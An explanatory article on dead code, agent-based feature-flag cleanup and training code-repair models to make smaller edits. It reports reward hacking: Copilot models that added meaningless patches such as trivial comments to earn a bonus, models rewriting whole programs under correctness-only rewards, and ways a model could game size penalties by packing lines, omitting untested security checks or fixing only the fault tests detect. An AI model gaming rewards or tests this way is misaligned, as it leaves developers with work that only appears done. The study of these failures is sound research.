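
Programmers call such code "dead", but they use the word in different ways. *Coding Guidelines and Undecidability* (2022) explains that MISRA C, a set of rules for safety-critical software, defines dead code as code that runs but could be removed without changing the program's behaviour. MISRA C puts code that can never run in a separate category, while several safety standards call that code dead too. The difference matters for agents' code because records of what ran can show that a helper function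 is unused, but not that a check that runs on every request is redundant.

Compilers and code-checking tools delete only code they can prove unnecessary (*The Order Is the Guarantee*, 2026). Compilers also remove dead code only from the compiled program, so an auditor still has to read it in the source. AI models can find less obvious unnecessary code. In *DCE-LLM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report a score above 94% for detecting unused and unreachable code, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

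Deleting dead code seems to help readers. *JavaScript Dead Code Identification, Elimination, and Empirical Assessment* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which dead code made programs harder to understand, and harder to maintain for developers who, like most outside auditors, didn't already know the code.

The most detailed recent results come from the delivery company DoorDash and concern feature flags, switches that let a company turn a feature on for some users before releasing it to everyone. Once everyone has the feature, the switch and the old code behind it serve no purpose, but they can still be dangerous. A trading firm once reused an old flag and reactivated dormant code, an accident that involved about $460 million within 45 minutes.

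*Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) describes how DoorDash's agents remove these flags. One agent looks up the flag's current setting in the live system, because the default in the code may be out of date. An engineer confirms the setting. Another agent then deletes the flag, the unused code and the tests for it, runs the remaining tests and opens a pull request.

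The agent's first attempt was acceptable in 31 of 50 removals, and another 14 were acceptable after small revisions. An engineer had to finish the other five, in which the agent had left some dead code behind. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs from any of the 50, though they don't say how long they watched for them. The average removal cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes, compared with an estimated one to two hours of an engineer's time. At that price, removing all 1,659 of DoorDash's outdated flags would cost about $8,000.

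This method is safer than trimming by tests alone because the live system provides separate evidence about which code users need. That evidence can still mislead, because a switch for shutting down a feature in an emergency may stay unchanged for years and look outdated though it is still needed. DoorDash keeps a list of flags that its system must not classify as outdated, and a company that deletes agents' unused code would need a similar list for rarely used security controls.

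## Training agents to make smaller changes

Users have to repeat for every task the instruction to keep changes small, and trimming requires extra test runs for every patch. Training could teach a model to make small changes by default, but a badly chosen training goal can teach it a bad habit that affects everything it writes afterwards.

### Rewards that ignore size

Companies train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common version, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. The score often comes from tests. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), for example, gives a finished patch a score of 1 if it passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

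If an agent fixes the upload crash with one line in one attempt and 60 lines in another, both patches score 1, so training does not reward the shorter one more. The recipe penalises long responses, but it applies the penalty to each turn separately, so an agent can still build up a large patch over many short turns.

Rewarding a model only for passing tests can make over-editing worse. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to repair programs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With a reward for correctness alone, the share of Verilog programs that the 7-billion-parameter model repaired rose from 57.4% to 68.4%. But the share of repairs that were both correct and no larger than the reference repair fell from 36.7% to 8.5%.

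Ke and colleagues think the model was rewriting large parts of each program until something worked, instead of finding the fault. In one of their examples, a Python function should round halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The faulty version rounded them toward zero, and fixing it required changing only two lines. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the whole function, and its version still rounded −14.5 to −14.

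### A reward that subtracts excess edits

Zhu and colleagues added size to the reward. They used excess edit distance, which is zero when a repair is as small as the known one:

reward for a passing repair = 0.1 − excess edit distance

reward for a failing repair = −0.2

Suppose a model makes four attempts to repair the same program. Their average reward is −0.1:

| Attempt | Excess | Reward | Compared with the average |
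|---|---|---|---|
| Passes, smallest repair | 0 | 0.1 | +0.2 |
| Passes, some extra edits | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Passes, bulky | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Fails | any | −0.2 | −0.1 |

Training would discourage the bulky correct repair twice as strongly as the wrong one. It would discourage the two equally if the excess were 0.3, since 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

Scoring large working fixes below failed attempts does little harm when every bug has a small fix, because the model can usually find a smaller one. On a hard bug, the model's only working fixes might all be large. The failed attempts would then score above the group's average, and training would make failure more likely.

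The reward can also penalize useful checks in short functions. The earlier free-delivery repair, which added a check for a missing quantity, had an excess of 0.45. Its reward would be −0.35, lower than the −0.2 for leaving the bug in place. The same repair in a 200-token function would get about 0.05.

### Four training methods compared

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 4,141 programs with between one and ten artificial faults each. They compared four methods:

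- **Imitation:** the model learns to reproduce the known smallest repair.
- **Filtered imitation:** the model writes eight repairs for each program and learns from the three smallest that pass.
- **Preference training:** the model learns to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the model writes 16 repairs for each program, and the reward above scores them.

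They then tested each version on the kinds of fault it had trained on and on 20 new kinds, such as swapping `min` with `max`. They also used LiveCodeBench, a general programming test, to see whether the training had damaged other skills. The untrained model scored 32.6% on that test.

| Method | Passed, familiar faults | Passed, new faults | Excess, new faults | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
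| Imitation | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Filtered imitation | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Imitation seems to have taught the model to reverse a particular list of faults. More than half of its repairs to programs with new faults failed, and the low excess figure for those programs covers only the repairs that passed. With reinforcement learning, the model repaired about as many new faults as with the other two methods, with roughly half the excess. It was also the only method that didn't lower the general programming score.

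Reinforcement learning had an advantage over two of the other methods, with 16 attempts per program to their eight. With eight attempts, it still passed 76.3% of the new faults, and its excess was even lower, at 0.030.

A second version of the experiment, with exactly one fault per program, includes the untrained model for comparison. Reinforcement learning made the repairs smaller, cutting the average excess from 0.089 to 0.024, but barely changed the pass rate, which rose from 74.5% to 75.3%.

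Zhu and colleagues suspect that training a model to make small edits changes its preferences rather than teaching it a new skill. To test this, they froze the model and trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The largest adapter they tried nearly matched full training, with a pass rate of 79.7% and an excess of 0.051. If the same holds for larger models, a company could train its model to make smaller edits fairly cheaply.

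Imitation may also work better when training emphasizes the code that should stay the same. *PAFT* (2026) did this by marking which tokens a repair should preserve. Compared with ordinary imitation, it raised pass rates in all six model-benchmark combinations and reduced edit distance by up to 32.6%. Its models and bugs differ from those of Zhu and colleagues, so the results don't show whether PAFT would match reinforcement learning.

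### Changes to the reward and a test on real Java bugs

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Zhu and colleagues retrained the model with other versions of it:

| Reward | Passed | Excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.68 |
| Edit size only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.28 |
| Edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.77 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.19 |

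The reward based only on edit size worked surprisingly well. Zhu and colleagues attribute this mostly to their data, in which the correct answer is also the smallest edit. With ordinary bug reports, a model could get the best score for small edits by changing nothing.

When the reward penalised complexity, the resulting repairs added about four times as much complexity as those from the best version. The researchers think the measure is too coarse for small repairs. Penalising a property of code therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reduce it.

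The models trained on artificial Python faults also made smaller edits when fixing real Java bugs. Zhu and colleagues tested them on bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection, using only those confined to a single method. The average repair shrank from 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 40.3 to 34.5 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

The pass rates stayed almost the same, at 7.0% after training for the smaller model and 14.5% for the larger one. These rates are so low that the figures on edit size come from a small minority of the bugs, probably the easier ones. Frontier models may have less to gain from the training, since the larger model improved less and models such as Claude Opus 4.7 already make small edits on the Python tests.

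### Comparing a model's repairs with one another

Zhu and colleagues' formula requires a known smallest repair, which ordinary bug reports don't come with. Ke and colleagues avoided this requirement by comparing the model's correct repairs of the same program with one another:

reward for a correct repair = 1 − 0.05 × *s*

reward for an incorrect repair = 0

Here *s* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how many lines the repair changes relative to the program's length. A correct repair of average size has an *s* of 0.5 and a reward of 0.975. One a standard deviation larger gets about 0.963, and one a standard deviation smaller gets about 0.987. A correct repair therefore always gets a higher reward than an incorrect one.

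The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the model's attempts at a program are correct, so on harder programs training rewards any repair that works. On easier programs nearly all the attempts pass, so even a difference of 0.02 helps determine which ones training favours.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Python: correct | Python: correct and no larger than the reference | Verilog: correct | Verilog: correct and no larger than the reference |
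|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and size | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

These gains are large, and the model repaired programs just as correctly. The 3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on Python, repairing 79.1% of the programs with the size penalty and 80.5% without it. When Ke and colleagues raised the maximum penalty from 0.05 to 0.25, the 7-billion-parameter model's Python score fell from 91.2% to 88.8%, and its repairs became less precise.

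### A capped penalty on patch size

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on real bugs from whole repositories. They scored each patch on whether it could be applied to the program and what share of the tests it passed, and then subtracted a penalty for size:

score = test score − *γ* × min(*η* × patch size, cap)

The constant *η* sets the penalty for each unit of size, and *γ* scales the whole penalty. If *γ* is 1, *η* is 0.001 per line and the cap is 0.1, a 20-line patch with a perfect test score of 1 scores 0.98 overall, while 100-line and 1,000-line patches with the same test score both get 0.90. The cap prevents a large correct patch from scoring far below a wrong one, but it also removes any reward for cutting a patch from 1,000 lines to 200.

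Li and colleagues use these scores to train a second model, which rates a patch from the changed lines alone. The agent's reward during training is that rating. This worked better than also giving the rating model the bug report and the surrounding code. But with only the patch as input, the rating model can't detect when a new function duplicates one already in the repository.

With the full training method, the model solved 40.7% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 17.8%. Li and colleagues don't report the size of its patches or any results without the size penalty. The paper is therefore evidence that a model can get better at repairs when trained with such a penalty, but not that the penalty makes the repairs smaller.

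Rewarding the model for producing text similar to the developer's patch worked less well than using the rating based on tests. The model solved 35.6% of the bugs, compared with 38.3% in otherwise similar training with the test-based rating. Many good repairs look quite different from the developer's. For 41% of the bugs the model fixed correctly, its patch shared less than half its tokens with the developer's.

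### A reward scaled by the developer's edit

*CROCODIL* (Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) studied models that edit code written by other models, as happens when a team uses several coding agents. Four open models changed more of one another's code than of their own in 14 of 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only seven.

To reduce unneeded edits, Zhong and colleagues multiplied a score for correctness by a score for size:

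size = (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1)

size score = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.33 × model's size ÷ developer's size)

reward = size score × test score

The test score gives 0.2 for code that compiles, up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old code passed, and up to 0.4 for passing tests that the old code failed. Dividing by the size of the developer's edit allows larger changes for bigger tasks.

Suppose the developer changed 99 characters on four lines, so the developer's size is 100 × 5 = 500:

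| Model's edit | Size | Size score | Test score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 characters on 4 lines, correct | 500 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 399 characters on 19 lines, correct | 8,000 | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |
| No change, old code still compiles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Leaving the old code unchanged scores much higher than the bulky correct edit. It even scores higher than a correct edit whose size, as defined here, is just over twice the developer's. This holds only if the old code compiles with the rest of the pull request. Often it doesn't, and then leaving it unchanged scores zero.

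Zhong and colleagues trained Olmo3 7B, an open model that over-edited more than the others, on 355 single-function tasks from real Rust pull requests. The trained model returned the code unchanged in 19.94% of the test tasks. It also tended to miss small but necessary edits. When a pull request renamed an error type from `LexError` to `Reject`, the model left the old name in the function it had to update.

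The edits got smaller after training. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit any tested model made on a task and 1 is the largest, the average for code written by Qwen3.5 fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Some of this drop came from edits that failed or changed nothing. On tasks the model solved both before and after training, the average fell 29%, from 0.31 to 0.22.

The trained model also solved slightly more of these tasks, 19.1% compared with 16.9%. Its success rate rose on code by all four other models but fell from 24.1% to 20.3% on its own code. A prompt with strict rules against unnecessary changes hardly affected the size of its edits.

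### Meaningless patches in GitHub Copilot

Rewarding a model for writing more can go wrong as easily as rewarding it for writing less. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes training a model that suggests edits while a programmer types. One response can contain several small patches for different places in the code. The team wanted more patches per response so that the programmer could accept one edit and see the next without waiting.

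Researchers tried adding a bonus to the reward, which was otherwise based on an AI judge's quality score. In one version, a response gained 0.1 for two patches or 0.2 for three or more, and lost 0.1 for only one. The response needed a quality score of at least 0.7 to get the bonus.

Even with that safeguard, models learned to collect the bonus by adding meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. The team compared nine models trained with some version of the bonus and nine trained without it. Those trained with it had a median of 1.41 patches per response, only slightly more than the 1.33 for those without, and their median acceptance rate on an internal benchmark was lower, at 30.7% compared with 34.4%. The team dropped the bonus, although the models also differed in other ways and Microsoft makes no statistical claims about the comparison.

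The same team later worried that suggestions were too short. When they removed a separate model that completed the current line, programmers accepted 22% fewer suggestions and kept 19% fewer of the suggested characters. The team suspected that some suggestions were fragments, such as a function's first line without its body or a test that didn't check anything. They added a second AI judge that scores these fragments zero.

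The team also added more examples of completed code to the training data. The model then sometimes repeated the line just above the cursor or a larger block of code, so the team had to add another rule to mark those repetitions as invalid.

### Edits that are too small

Penalties on size can also make code denser without reducing what an auditor has to understand. Ke and colleagues count lines, so a model could reduce the penalty by putting five statements on one line. Zhong and colleagues count both lines and characters, which makes joining lines less useful but rewards naming a variable `q` instead of `quantity`. Zhu and colleagues count tokens, so neither trick helps, but a model might still reduce the penalty by packing several steps into one long expression.

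A model may also learn to leave out checks that no test covers, since they add to the size of an edit but not to its test score. TRIM can similarly delete an untested security check, but that mistake affects only one patch, and a reviewer might notice the deletion. A model that has learned to omit such checks could do so in every program it writes, with no deleted line for a reviewer to see.

Agents are also likely to cut back on tests if the penalty counts them. In Goel and colleagues' trial with artificial bugs, tests that agents had added or strengthened caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed, about 5% of the total. A penalty on code volume should therefore count product code separately from tests.

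Finally, an edit can be too small to fix the cause. Suppose a 20-token function has two wrong tokens, but the tests detect only one. The full repair replaces both tokens, a distance of 0.1, and gets a reward of 0.1 under Zhu and colleagues' formula. A model that corrects only the detected fault has a distance of 0.05 and an excess of −0.05, so it gets 0.15. Treating a negative excess as zero would only make the two rewards equal.

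An agent could stop the upload crash by ignoring every error that occurs while the program reads a file. That takes very few lines and passes the test for empty files, but it could weaken security because it also hides errors from damaged or malicious files. A proper fix might need a longer patch.

### New software without a reference patch

Trainers can judge the size of a repair against the existing program, because most of it should stay the same. A new booking system has no earlier program to preserve and usually no developer's version to compare it with. Trainers could follow Ke and colleagues and compare the lengths of several working versions. But if every version is padded, the least padded one still gets the best score, and the shortest version may lack features that the tests don't cover.

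A trainer could also measure excess code by trimming what the agent wrote. Mathai and colleagues define the ideal patch as the shortest version of the agent's own patch that still does the task. The same idea could be applied to a new program, penalising the agent for any code that trimming removes, without needing a developer's version. The extra test runs would slow training, and the penalty would be only as reliable as the tests.

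Goel and colleagues suggest trimming the training examples before models learn to imitate them, by removing the blocks that the tests don't need. This would be risky without further checks, because they found in their experiments that many of those blocks do something the developer's patch also does.

The smallest change now may make later changes larger, so anyone designing a reward for new software would also have to decide how far ahead to look. A reward that scores each change separately can't account for this. Scoring the agent after several rounds of changes would make training much more expensive, but it would encourage the agent to reorganise code early.

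### Untested on frontier agents and on security

The experiments that measured smaller edits used models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters and mostly gave them one function or short program at a time. Li and colleagues used a larger model and whole repositories, but didn't report patch sizes. None of these studies trained a frontier agent that searches a repository, edits several files and runs tests for hours. Such an agent has more ways to avoid a size penalty, such as importing a large package or moving code into a file that the penalty doesn't count.

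None of these experiments counted vulnerabilities before and after training. Training for smaller edits may reduce vulnerabilities by leaving working code alone, or increase them by discouraging the agent from adding security checks. A useful trial would train two copies of the same model, one with the size penalty and one without, and give both the same features to build. Security experts could then count the flaws in each set of programs, including missing login and permission checks, because the main danger is that the agent leaves out code it should have written.

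### What developers tell their models

The GitHub Copilot report is a rare detailed account of how a company trains a product not to make unneeded changes. Microsoft's team started from the principle that the best response is sometimes no edit. In 45% of the examples for the first stage of training, the correct answer was to suggest nothing, and in the later reinforcement learning, any edit in such a case scored zero. This taught the model when to make no suggestion, but the method may not carry over to an agent that has to finish a whole task, because Copilot's model suggests small edits to a person who is typing.

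Anthropic has addressed over-engineering through instructions. In its prompting guide, it warned users that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, tended to create extra files, add unnecessary abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. It suggested telling the model to skip validation for situations that can't happen, but to keep it for data from users or outside services.

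Unlike that advice, the rewards in these experiments don't account for where an attacker can reach the program. They penalise a redundant check on an internal calculation as much as a check of the same size on a public login form.
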